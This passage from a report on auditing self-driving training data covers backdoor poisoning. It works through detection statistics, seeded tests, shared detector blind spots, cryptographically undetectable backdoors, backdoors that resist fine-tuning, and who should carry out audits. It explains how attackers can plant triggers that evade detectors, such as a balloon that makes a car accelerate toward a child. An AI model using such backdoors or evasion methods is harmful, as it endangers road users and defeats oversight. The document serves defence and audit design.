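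To estimate how hard such a backdoor is to find, they sampled 1,000 subnetworks from each of 12 poisoned SuperNets. The attack was detectable in 4 to 67 of the 1,000 from each SuperNet. An auditor picking subnetworks at random would have to test 66 on average to detect the attack, and 250 for the hardest SuperNet. With ordinary poisoning, the auditor would detect it in the first subnetwork tested.

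These are averages, so an auditor who wants to be confident of finding the attack has to test more. If 4 subnetworks in 1,000 reveal it, testing 250 gives a 63% chance of picking at least one of them, and a 95% chance requires testing about 750. Both figures assume the detector never misses the backdoor in a subnetwork that has it.

Oygenblik and colleagues used small images of traffic signs and everyday objects and did not test a car. The practical lesson is to limit which subnetworks the car can run. If the developer approves only six and the car's software blocks the rest, the auditor can test all six.

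### What to check again after an update

Driving models change often, and repeating the whole audit each time would be slow and expensive. A workable rule is to repeat only the checks on whatever has changed, and to retest the finished model whenever its weights change.

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| New clips or labels | Provenance checks and screening of the new data, then trigger tests on the retrained model |
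| New labelling or teacher model | A scan of that model, and independent relabelling of a sample of its output |
| New base model or adapter | A scan before and after fine-tuning, the before-and-after comparison and all trigger tests |
| New training code, design or settings | A review of the changes, and a comparison with a model trained the old way on the same data |
| A smaller or compressed version for the car | All trigger tests on that version |
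| New subnetworks, or new rules for choosing them | Tests of every subnetwork that the car can now use |
| A newly discovered trigger or detection method | A search of the stored data, and tests of every model still on the road |

The developer should screen the combined dataset at regular intervals, as well as each new batch. An attacker could spread the 250 balloon clips over 50 weekly updates, five at a time, and each batch might look harmless.

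If a developer starts each update from the previous release's weights, the backdoor may remain in those weights even after an auditor finds the balloon clips and the developer deletes them. More fine-tuning on clean data may not remove it. The developer should retrain from weights saved before any of those clips entered training.

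## How much a clean audit result proves

An auditor who finds no poison in a million clips may have a clean dataset or may have missed an attack. The balloon example, with 250 poisoned clips in the million, helps show how large an attack each kind of check could miss.

### Opening clips at random

Suppose reviewers open $n$ clips at random from a dataset of $N$, and $K$ of the $N$ are poisoned. Each poisoned clip has a chance of $1-n/N$ of staying unopened, so the chance that the reviewers open none of them is about

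$$\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^K$$

If 250 of a million clips are poisoned, reviewers who open about 12,000 have a 95% chance of opening at least one poisoned clip.

The same formula can be used to interpret a clean inspection. If reviewers open 12,000 clips and find nothing, the auditor can rule out 250 or more poisoned clips with 95% confidence. An attack with 100 poisoned clips would still have a 30% chance of going undetected. Ruling out smaller attacks takes far more work, as the table shows, assuming each clip takes 30 seconds to review.

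| Smallest attack to rule out | Clips to open | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 250 clips | 12,000 | 100 |
| 100 clips | 29,500 | 246 |
| 10 clips | 259,000 | 2,160 |
| 1 clip | 950,000 | 7,920 |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every poisoned clip they open. If they recognise only one in four, they have to open about 48,000 clips for the same chance of finding the 250-clip attack. They would recognise almost none of the clean-label balloon clips, so even opening the whole dataset might not help.

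### Reviewing what a detector flags

A detector can direct reviewers to the more suspicious clips. Li and colleagues measured average rates of 98.4% recall and 5.4% false positives for TraceGuard. At those rates, it would find 246 of the 250 poisoned clips but also flag about 54,000 clean ones, so only about one in 220 flags would be correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the poisoning rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

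$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

At a poisoning rate of 10%, 67% of the same detector's flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct in the balloon example, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.025%, or 1/220 of TraceGuard's average.

Reviewing all the flagged clips at 30 seconds each would take one person about 450 hours, or 11 weeks. In the pedestrian study by Penquitt and colleagues, careful review took about 78 seconds per box. At that speed, the job would take 1,175 hours, or 29 weeks. The workload is also hard to predict, because TraceGuard's false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 16% across attacks.

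Detecting an attack takes much less time than removing every poisoned clip. If 246 of the flagged clips are poisoned, reviewers who open 660 flagged clips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This review takes about five and a half hours.

Counting the flagged clips cannot replace this review. The detector would flag about 54,000 clips in a clean dataset and about 54,230 in the poisoned one, and chance alone can change the total by more than that difference.

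All these figures are probably too favourable, because Li and colleagues measured the error rates at much higher poisoning rates, and TraceGuard missed every poisoned sample in some of their low-rate trials. If that happened here, reviewers could open all 54,000 flagged clips, find nothing wrong and report a clean result.

How much that result should reassure anyone depends on which attacks the audit can detect. Suppose the auditor believed beforehand that there was a 10% chance of an attack, and that the audit reliably detects nine out of ten equally likely kinds of attack but always misses the tenth. After a clean result, the chance of an attack is

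$$\frac{0.10\times0.10}{0.10\times0.10+0.90}\approx1.1\%$$

If the audit detects only half the kinds of poisoning, a clean result lowers the chance that the data is poisoned from 10% to 5.3%. If the attacker knows the audit's methods and chooses a kind it misses, the chance stays at 10%. Nobody has reliable figures for the inputs to this calculation in driving, so an auditor should not put a single probability of safety in a report.

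### Testing the audit with hidden poisons

An auditor can measure recall directly with a **seeded test**, in which someone hides harmless test poisons in a copy of the data and counts how many the audit finds. The reviewers must not know which clips contain them, and the developer must delete the copy afterwards so that nobody trains on it.

Suppose the audit's true recall for one kind of poison is $R$. If it finds or misses each test poison independently, the chance that it finds all $n$ is $R^n$. With a recall of 95%, the chance of finding all 59 is

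$$0.95^{59}\approx0.048$$

An audit whose recall is below 95% would find all 59 poisoned samples less than 5% of the time. If an audit finds all 59, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 95% for that kind of poison. The confidence level describes how rarely a weak audit would pass the test, not the probability that this particular audit is good enough.

To find the number of test poisons for any required recall $R_0$ at 95% confidence, the auditor solves $R_0^n\le0.05$:

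$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R_0}$$

To claim a recall of 95%, the auditor needs 59 test poisons, and the audit has to catch all of them. A claim of 99% needs 299. If the audit misses one of 59, the auditor can claim a recall of only about 92%. A test that allows one miss and still supports the 95% claim needs 93 test poisons, and the auditor has to decide to allow that miss before seeing the results.

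A dataset can pass an audit and still contain poisoned samples. At 95% recall, an audit would miss 12 or 13 of the 250 balloon clips on average, and at 99% it would miss two or three.

It is reasonable to assume independence if the check judges each clip separately and the test clips come from different scenes. Fifty-nine nearly identical frames from one drive would amount to little more than a single trial.

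The assumption that test poisons are found or missed independently can fail badly for detectors that look for groups. TraceGuard often found either all of an attack's poisons or almost none. A detector that finds the whole group in half of all datasets and misses it in the other half has an average recall of 50%, but it also has a 50% chance of finding all 59 test poisons in a single run. To apply the formula to such a detector, the auditor has to count each run as one trial and hide a separate group in each of 59 copies of the data. At about six hours per run for a million samples, TraceGuard would need about 15 days on one machine.

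A detector that finds a hidden group of 299 samples might miss a group of 100, so the auditor should test with groups as small as the smallest attack of concern.

The result applies only to the kind of poison that the auditor hid. Suppose all 59 test poisons are balloon clips with false labels, and the audit finds them by comparing each label with the car's speed. The audit could miss every clean-label balloon clip and still get the same result, because the test contained none. Adding more clips with false labels would make the recall estimate for that kind more precise but would not measure recall for clean-label clips.

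If an auditor mixes several kinds of poison in one set of 59 test poisons, the result supports a claim only about that mixture. Separate claims about five kinds require 59 test poisons of each, or 295 in total. Running five tests also gives a weak audit five chances to pass by luck. To be 95% confident in all five claims together, the auditor can run each test at 99% confidence, which takes 90 test poisons of each kind, or 450 in total. These claims don't cover any new kind of poison an attacker could invent.

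### Detectors that miss the same samples

Two detectors with 90% recall each miss 10% of the poisoned samples. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%, and together they will find 99%. If they miss exactly the same samples, adding the second detector changes nothing. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{A misses})\times P(\text{B misses, given that A misses})$$

The second factor is high when the detectors depend on the same encoder or look for the same sign of poison.

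Li and colleagues' results for image-text similarity, VDC and the density filter suggest that such overlap is common. If the three filters' misses were independent across all the attacks, their average recall implies that together they would find about 69% of the poisons. But adding up their recall for each attack and capping the sum at 100% gives a maximum of only 62% on average. The true figure may be lower, because this maximum assumes that no two filters found the same sample, and some probably did.

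The three filters tended to fail on the same attacks. In seven of the 19 attacks, all three together could have found at most 31% of the poisons. Running all three would also combine their false positives, which could reach 31% of the clean data.

An auditor can measure how much the detectors' misses overlap by running every detector on the same seeded test. Suppose two detectors each miss 20 of 200 test poisons. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss about two of the same poisons, for a combined recall of 99%. If they miss 15 of the same poisons, combined recall is only 92.5%. A check that uses different information, such as the upload history, is more likely to find what an image-text filter misses, but the auditor should test that too.

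### Triggers that look like natural features

Better detectors and more test poisons can't remove every source of doubt. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature by looking at the data alone. Their argument has four premises:

1. A backdoor trigger is a feature that the model has learned to associate with an answer.
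2. Clean data contains features that work the same way. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection answer "tennis ball", though nobody poisoned the data.
3. An attacker can use a plausible feature as a trigger. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and kept the correct label. The trained classifier then tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to other pictures.
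4. Nobody has a precise description of which features natural images should contain and how often.

Every detector therefore needs a further assumption about the clean data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four such assumptions in existing defences, and an attack can violate each one.

| Assumption | Defence that relies on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples have distinctive embeddings | Activation clustering and spectral signatures | The attacker makes the embeddings blend in |
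| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size | Trigger reconstruction | The trigger is a hat or another ordinary object |
| Poisoned samples don't help the model with clean inputs | Detectors that compare how groups of samples affect one another's accuracy | Clean-label samples can help |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Certified defences, which limit how much a few samples can change the answer | The model needs rare examples |

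Certified defences offer the firmest guarantee, but they require training many models, each on a small share of the data. Each model's output counts as one vote, and the manoeuvre with the most votes wins. For example, if 1,001 models are each trained on a separate set of about 1,000 clips, 250 poisoned clips can change at most 250 votes. The attack can't change the result if the winning manoeuvre leads by more than 500 votes. But a model trained on only 1,000 clips would probably drive badly, and many of the sets would contain no example of a rare hazard.

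Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output improves on samples with that feature when one more such sample joins the training data:

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

$g(k)$ is the average output after training on $k$ samples with the feature. One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps the model recognise that breed, but one more photograph containing sky makes little difference. A working backdoor must be strong at some value of $k$, because the trigger does nothing without poisoned samples and works once there are enough of them.

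An exact search would provably find all the poisoned samples if the trigger is the strongest feature by a sufficient margin and a simple formula can predict each sample's effect on training. That search is too slow in practice, so eight tests on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the data poisoned, used an approximation. Removing the highest-scoring samples and retraining raised accuracy on images with the trigger from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%. It lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

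Each test required training 100,000 small models, which rules out the method for a large driving model. The assumption also failed in one test because the models had already learned the trigger fully from half the data, so more poison had no effect. The researchers fixed this by training on smaller subsets, but they found the problem using their knowledge of which samples were poisoned, and an auditor wouldn't know that.

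The argument that poisoning can't be detected without assumptions is persuasive, though it depends on examples rather than a formal proof. It also applies only to the contents of the data. A provenance record could show that someone pasted the hats onto the photographs, even if the pictures look natural. And for road safety, the origin of a feature may not matter. If a car accelerates towards a child whenever it detects a balloon, the developer has to fix the fault whether an attacker or a coincidence caused it.

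### Backdoors hidden with cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, reach a stronger conclusion about a stronger attacker. They prove that some backdoors are undetectable under these premises:

1. The attacker trains the model or controls the random numbers used in training.
2. The tester has a realistic amount of computing time.
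3. Certain mathematical problems that underpin modern cryptography are too hard to solve in that time.

Their first construction works on any classifier. The attacker adds a hidden program that checks part of each input for a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a model that approves loans. The attacker can change a few digits of an application so that they form a valid signature, and the model then approves the loan. A tester who can only submit applications cannot practically find one that triggers the backdoor.

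An auditor who inspects the weights might still notice the signature check. The second construction withstands that inspection too, even if the auditor has all the training data. The attacker runs the normal training method on genuine data and changes only the random numbers. But the proof covers two simple kinds of network with random features, not the large networks used for driving.

Later work tries to extend the result. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) presents a version for standard image networks and also relies on a hardness assumption. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims to construct a backdoor that no test could detect, even with unlimited computing power.

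These results are most relevant to a base model from an untrusted supplier. They don't establish that someone who only contributes training clips can plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces, citing the success of spectral signatures. Their triggers are precise changes to the input, which would be harder to deliver through a camera than through a loan application, though they mention a variant that tolerates some noise.

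Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who can affect training only through the labels can't plant a trigger rule that is impossible for a defender to work out. If the model can learn the rule from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with an equal number of similar examples can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

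Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule depended on a single position in the input. Neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

This proof is of limited help to an auditor because it requires the defender to have examples correctly labelled as with or without the trigger. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has no such examples, though investigators might collect them after a series of crashes. The proof also does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, and it is about working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

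### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a developer might try to make any backdoor harmless without looking for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

Their method avoids querying the model directly on an input that an attacker may have chosen. Suppose the correct price for sending a parcel is 3 euros plus 2 euros per kilogram, but a backdoored model answers 100 euros for a parcel of exactly 5 kilograms. The software instead queries the model on random weights, such as 1 and 3 kilograms, and gets 5 and 9 euros. A straight line through those answers gives the correct price of 13 euros at 5 kilograms. The software repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so the result stays correct even if a few more answers are corrupted.

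The real method does this for inputs with many dimensions and has versions for polynomials and some yes-or-no functions. It needs no access to the weights and makes no assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor, but the model must be accurate on most inputs. The correct answers must also follow one of these mathematical forms, at least approximately, and nobody has shown that correct driving decisions do. A single traffic light changing from red to green can reverse the right decision, and the midpoint between two camera images is usually not a realistic road scene.

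A simpler defence, randomised smoothing, runs the model on several noisy copies of the input and combines its answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that it can neutralise a backdoor if the trigger changes the input by less than the noise does. But an attacker who expects the noise can make the model give the wrong answer for every input near the chosen one, or use a larger trigger, such as a balloon, that would remain visible under any noise mild enough for the model to detect the road.

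More fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that a model is clean either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but the standard training method no longer changes it. A developer would probably notice that such a model had stopped learning, but might miss a subtler version.

The wider theory gives mixed results. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending a model is exactly as hard as learning the task from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defence can be easier than learning, but it is impossible for models complex enough that their calculations can be hidden.

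A developer can also try to prevent the attack by verifying the training run. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest preventing backdoors that depend on altered random numbers by having the customer supply those numbers and require proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs take much more computing than the training itself and require a standard training method. They are harder to use when the customer also relies on the supplier to design the model, as a developer does when downloading a finished base model.

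## Who should carry out the audit

Choosing an auditor means weighing access against independence. Most of the checks described so far need the training data, the model's weights or both, and few people outside the developer have either. The people with the best access also have reasons not to find anything, because finding a poisoned clip could delay a release or lead to a recall.

### Six possible auditors

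| Auditor | What it can see | Skills and computing | Independence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's data team | Everything the developer holds | Knows the pipeline and has the developer's computers | None, because it checks its own work | Developer |
| Separate team in the same firm | The same, if the board insists | Needs its own specialists but can share the computers | Partial: different managers, same employer | Developer |
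| Carmaker auditing its supplier | What the contract allows | Knows the vehicle but may lack AI specialists | Partial: wants a safe car and a punctual launch | Carmaker |
| Accredited testing body | What the client or the law allows | Experienced in testing, but new to poisoned data and short of computing | Fairly high, though it lives on fees | Usually the manufacturer |
| Approval authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | Few specialists and little computing | High, but open to political pressure | Taxpayers and applicants |
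| Public laboratory | What the developer agrees to share, unless a law says otherwise | Can employ researchers and build its own tools | High | Taxpayers |

A data team that audits itself for poisoning might include the attacker. In Dahme's experiment with relabelled trucks, the assumed attacker could be an employee or a labelling contractor. Even an honest team would tend to trust the suppliers and software it chose.

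A carmaker can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't allow an audit, but its audit rights usually don't extend to the supplier's own suppliers. If the supplier built its driving model on downloaded weights, as a user of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 would, it can't show the carmaker training data that it has never seen itself. A supplier with ten customers might face ten separate audits of the same dataset, so one audit that all ten customers accept would be cheaper.

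Liability depends on the country and the contract, but a manufacturer that hires an auditor usually remains liable. After a crash, the injured person would usually claim against the carmaker, which could try to recover the money from its software supplier. If an internal team carries out the audit, its employer is legally responsible for its mistakes. A testing body is liable to its client under a contract that may cap the damages, and in some countries injured people may also be able to sue it. Claims against a public authority or laboratory tend to be harder to win, so the authority, which has the most power to stop a release, may risk the least money if it wrongly allows one.

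### Approval before sale and self-certification

Whether a car needs outside review before it goes on sale depends on where the manufacturer sells it. In the European Union, Japan and many other countries, the manufacturer must get a certificate for each type of vehicle, called type approval, from an approval authority such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. The authority, or a technical service it designates, examines documents, tests vehicles and audits some of the manufacturer's processes. Technical services are often private testing companies, such as the German TÜV firms. Once the authority has approved the type, the manufacturer can sell matching cars without an official test of each one.

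In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, sets safety standards but doesn't approve models before sale. It tests some cars already on the market, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars.

A type-approval authority could require a poisoning audit before granting approval. Under self-certification, the manufacturer would decide whether to audit, unless a state permit, an insurer or a customer's contract required it. Federal investigators would probably ask for the training data only after a series of crashes, when the developer might no longer have the records.

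Type approval has weaknesses too. The manufacturer can choose the technical service and usually pays it. Within the EU, the manufacturer can also choose which country's authority to apply to, so a strict examiner may lose business to a lenient one. The developer may retrain the model many times after the examination.

### How ready the testing bodies are

Testing bodies are still developing the skills for this work. Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues found no generally accepted standards, methods or tools for auditing AI in *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2021). The group included staff from several TÜV firms, the car parts supplier Bosch and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

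Two years later, BSI tried out an audit with the testing company TÜViT and the car-parts supplier ZF. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (2023) describe 50 proposed requirements, three of which they applied to a system that recognises traffic signs. The system had to stay within an allowed error in the worst conditions, its training and test data had to be independent, and the developer had to explain the model's decisions. None of the three requires a search for poisoned samples. The team also chose a fairly simple application, so the trial is of little use for estimating the effort needed to audit a complete driving model.

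BSI has since written a guideline on setting and testing AI security requirements for cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists the guideline on the January 2025 agenda of the United Nations group that works on rules for automated vehicles.

### The argument for outsiders

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that companies developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, shouldn't assess their own safety. Many of the facts that matter for safety are confidential, so the public can't check a company's claims. An outside auditor can examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion without revealing the material. If auditors examine several companies in the same way, insurers can also compare the results when they set premiums.

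Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in who does the audits. But the conflict they describe is real, because a developer that finds 250 suspicious clips one week before launch has to choose between an expensive delay and an optimistic reading of the evidence.

The paper defines four levels of assurance, with cost estimates that it calls very uncertain:

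- At the lowest level, auditors work for a few weeks to a few months and rely heavily on the company's own statements. This might cost $300,000 to $600,000.
- At the next level, they spend months gathering most of the evidence themselves, for about $1 million or more.
- The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They include access to training data and continuous monitoring of the company.

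Brundage and colleagues consider the third level very difficult today and the fourth infeasible. Much of the difficulty comes from having to detect hidden training runs and deliberate deception anywhere in a company. A poisoning audit does need access to the training data, but searching one declared driving dataset is a much smaller job. The developer is also normally the victim of poisoning, so an auditor has more reason to expect cooperation, though that may change if the search finds something embarrassing.

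### The argument for insiders

The strongest practical argument for having insiders carry out the audit is the amount of data. Copying 10 petabytes of fleet recordings to an outside laboratory over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three months. The laboratory would then need enough computers to process them. Privacy law might also forbid the transfer, because the recordings show people and number plates.

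Insiders also know the pipeline. They may know why one vendor's clips are flagged more often, or that a software update changed thousands of labels in one afternoon. An outsider could need weeks to find out either.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, recommend an internal audit team that checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board, so the managers whose work it checks can't suppress its findings. The team is supposed to have unrestricted access to information. It can also keep up with frequent releases, which Gomez and colleagues put at roughly one every 110 days for major frontier models. At that pace, an auditor who visited once a year would miss about two releases in three. Driving models may follow a different schedule, but the same problem arises whenever a developer retrains between visits.

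Reporting to the board offers no protection if the board wants the release to go ahead. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that in-house teams may raise more doubts about independence than outside firms do. One of their options is a mixed team, with an internal chief auditor and outside specialists. They also present internal audit as an addition to outside evaluation, so their disagreement with Brundage and colleagues is mostly about emphasis. Neither paper measures which kind of auditor finds more faults, and neither deals with poisoned driving data.

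### What auditors lose with query-only access

As a compromise, a developer may offer to let outside auditors send inputs to the finished model and read its outputs, but see nothing else. Google took a similar position in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) quotes this claim and calls it unsubstantiated.

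*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a milder view, treating query access as the minimum for an informative audit because the results show how the actual system behaves. It also notes that query access avoids some of the risks of deeper access, but it does not settle when an auditor needs more.

An auditor looking for poisoning clearly needs more than the ability to query the model. Casper and colleagues report that query-only methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. In the earlier example, a roadside balloon appeared in one scene in 100,000. An auditor sending random scenes to the model would need about 300,000 scenes for a 95% chance of including at least one balloon. A model that is right 96% of the time would make about 12,000 ordinary mistakes on those scenes, and any balloon failure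 would be mixed in with them.

An auditor with access to the weights can search systematically for a trigger but can't examine the training data. Casper and colleagues put training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with code, documentation and the developer's own test results. A poisoning audit needs both kinds of access, because a backdoor can come from the base model or from the developer's own data.

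Query access is most useful once somebody has found a possible trigger, because testers can then test the trigger on the version of the model that runs in the car. The developer shouldn't know the test scenes in advance. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows them could adjust the model's answers on the tests without fixing the underlying fault.

### Bringing the auditor to the data

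Outside auditors can avoid copying the recordings by working on the developer's premises or on its computers. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. They also describe a remote version, in which the developer gives auditors a mock model and mock data in the same format as the real ones. The auditors use these to write their tests, then submit the tests to run on the real system. A testing body could prepare a poison detector this way, receive only the numbers of suspicious clips, and then visit the developer to inspect those clips.

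The arrangement has to assure the developer that its model and recordings won't leak, and assure the auditor that the developer can't watch or influence the tests. Special hardware may eventually help. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial in which the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure enclaves to protect both sides during evaluations, though only on small systems that were not in production.

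The developer could still give an outsider working inside its systems a cleaned-up copy of the dataset. **Escrowed manifests** reduce this risk. Before training, the developer deposits the signed list of clip hashes and sources with an independent custodian, who opens it only under agreed conditions, such as an audit or a fatal crash. The hashes of a million clips take up only 32 megabytes and reveal no footage. If the developer later removes the balloon clips from the auditor's copy, that copy won't match the list. The auditor still needs the checks described earlier to link the listed data to the finished model.

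A seeded test run by outsiders lets the developer's own auditors do most of the searching without anyone having to trust their word. A testing body or public laboratory hides test poisons in a copy of the data, inside the developer's systems, and gives the custodian a sealed list of them. The developer's auditors then search the copy with their usual methods. When they finish, the outsiders open the list, count the poisons found and the false alarms, and watch the developer delete the copy.

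A test clip from an unfamiliar camera, or one with no upload history, would be easy to spot for reasons unrelated to the poison. The outsiders should therefore edit the developer's own clips, or borrow one of its cars to stage clean-label scenes. They should also create realistic upload histories for the test clips and sign them with a key that works only in the test copy.

A laboratory that runs comparable tests at several developers can compare their recall for each kind of poison. It would have to change the poisons regularly, or developers would tune their detectors to the familiar ones.

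### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Two American states passed laws on AI audits in 2026. A vehicle rule could adapt wording from both laws, although neither legislature wrote its law for vehicles.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train general-purpose models using more than $10^{26}$ calculations.

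The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, but it can make them work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These terms would suit an audit of private driving data quite well.

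The auditors, though, check whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements on managing and disclosing catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons or a model that escapes human control. The law doesn't require them to search training data for poisoned samples. It might cover the company that supplies a driving model's base model, but a model built only to drive wouldn't meet its definition of a general-purpose model.

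A vehicle rule should also give regulators more information than Illinois does. There, the developer publishes a redacted report and sends the same version to the state. No state body has an explicit right to the full report, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A public report on a poisoned driving model would have to leave out any trigger that still works, or readers could use it. But the approval authority would need to know the trigger to decide whether the cars can stay on the road.

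California's law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates the auditors instead. It requires the state to set up a public registry of auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who, as the developer's employee, had a major role in the audited work during the previous 12 months. Under a similar rule for vehicles, a company that built a developer's labelling system couldn't audit the labels.

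The auditor's report must also describe any important gaps in the evidence or access. A reader could then tell a clean result based on the full dataset from one based on a few thousand queries. Registration is not a recommendation by the state, and the law doesn't require any developer to commission an audit. The law defines an audit broadly enough that it might apply if California later required poisoning audits for driverless cars.

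### Dividing the work

Brundage and colleagues describe how dairy farmers, processing plants and government inspectors each test milk separately, so one may catch contamination that another missed. In a similar arrangement for driving data, insiders would do most of the searching for poisoned samples, and outsiders would measure how well they do it.

| Audit step | Who does the work | Who checks it |
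|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Data team, which also deposits the manifest | Internal audit team, then a testing body that compares the data with the deposit |
| Screening of new clips, and sensor and label checks | Data team, at every update | Internal audit team, which sets the thresholds and reviews a sample of clips |
| Detectors that need a trial training run | Internal audit team | Testing body, which repeats a run on the developer's computers |
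| Scan of the base model | Developer, with records that the carmaker's contract obliges suppliers to provide | Public laboratory for widely used models, testing body for others |
| Tests before and after fine-tuning | Internal audit team | Testing body, with its own secret scenes |
| Seeded test | Testing body or public laboratory hides the poisons, and the developer's teams search | Approval authority, which receives the full results |
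| Decision to allow the vehicle on the road | Approval authority | Courts, if somebody challenges the decision |
| Investigation after a suspicious crash | Public investigators, using the deposited manifest | A laboratory that had no part in the original audit |

The public laboratory's main job would be to scan base models that many developers download. One thorough scan could replace dozens of weaker ones, and the laboratory could warn every user if it later found a backdoor. It would have to scan the exact version that developers use.

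The United States has no federal authority that approves cars before sale, so no agency is in place to receive the seeded-test results and decide whether a car can be sold. It could fill part of that gap without adopting type approval. Under the European system of CE marking, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, manufacturers declare that their own products comply, but an accredited body must first review the design and test the product if the risk is high. American manufacturers could likewise keep certifying their own cars, but would first need a report from an accredited testing body for any car driven by a trained model.

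## What vehicle standards and regulations require today

None of the main vehicle rules appears to require a developer to search its training data for poisoned samples. Several require broader safety or security work, which an examiner could cite as a reason to ask about poisoning. The European Union's AI Act mentions data poisoning by name, but most of its requirements don't apply directly to vehicles.

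Regulations bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them, while technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Manufacturers often follow standards to show an authority that they have met a regulation.

### Safety standards

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, is the most useful standard for a data auditor. It gives voluntary guidance on AI in safety-related functions of road vehicles. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", but only the contents list and introductory pages are free, and readers have to pay for the clauses.

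Clause 11 covers the life cycle of a dataset, with parts on safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. The part on safety analysis takes up about six of the clause's 16 pages. A developer could use this analysis to examine who might tamper with the data and what harm would follow.

If the developer doesn't ask this, the later steps may not make up for it. Verification normally checks a dataset against its stated requirements, and the balloon dataset could meet all the usual ones on coverage, variety and label accuracy. The attacker's 250 false labels would barely change the overall error rate.

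Clause 8 covers assurance arguments, in which a developer makes claims about an AI system's safety and gives evidence for them. It has parts on categories of evidence, on numerical targets and qualitative arguments, and on evaluating the finished argument. An annex contains an example. The recall measured in a seeded test would fit into such an argument. But no heading in the contents list mentions poisoning, tampering or security.

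In the specification's introduction, ISO explains that it considered it impossible to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because developers use AI in so many ways and the technology changes so quickly. The specification concentrates instead on principles for a "project-specific assurance argument". Each developer has to decide whether its argument should deal with poisoned data.

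Clause 14 includes retraining and re-approval after a vehicle is on the road, and clause 15 covers confidence in the software tools used to develop AI. An auditor could reasonably treat an automatic labeller as one of those tools.

ISO 21448, a voluntary standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as a camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. An annex discusses machine learning, but the public scope statement excludes "cybersecurity threats", so the standard doesn't cover deliberate poisoning.

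That exclusion could leave training data unchecked. When a car accelerates towards a child because of a balloon, every part of the car is working and the model is doing what it learned to do. To a safety engineer, this looks like a weakness ISO 21448 covers, but the cause is an attack, which is the security engineers' responsibility. Those engineers may be used to protecting the car's electronics and never look at the training data, so each team could assume the other has checked it.

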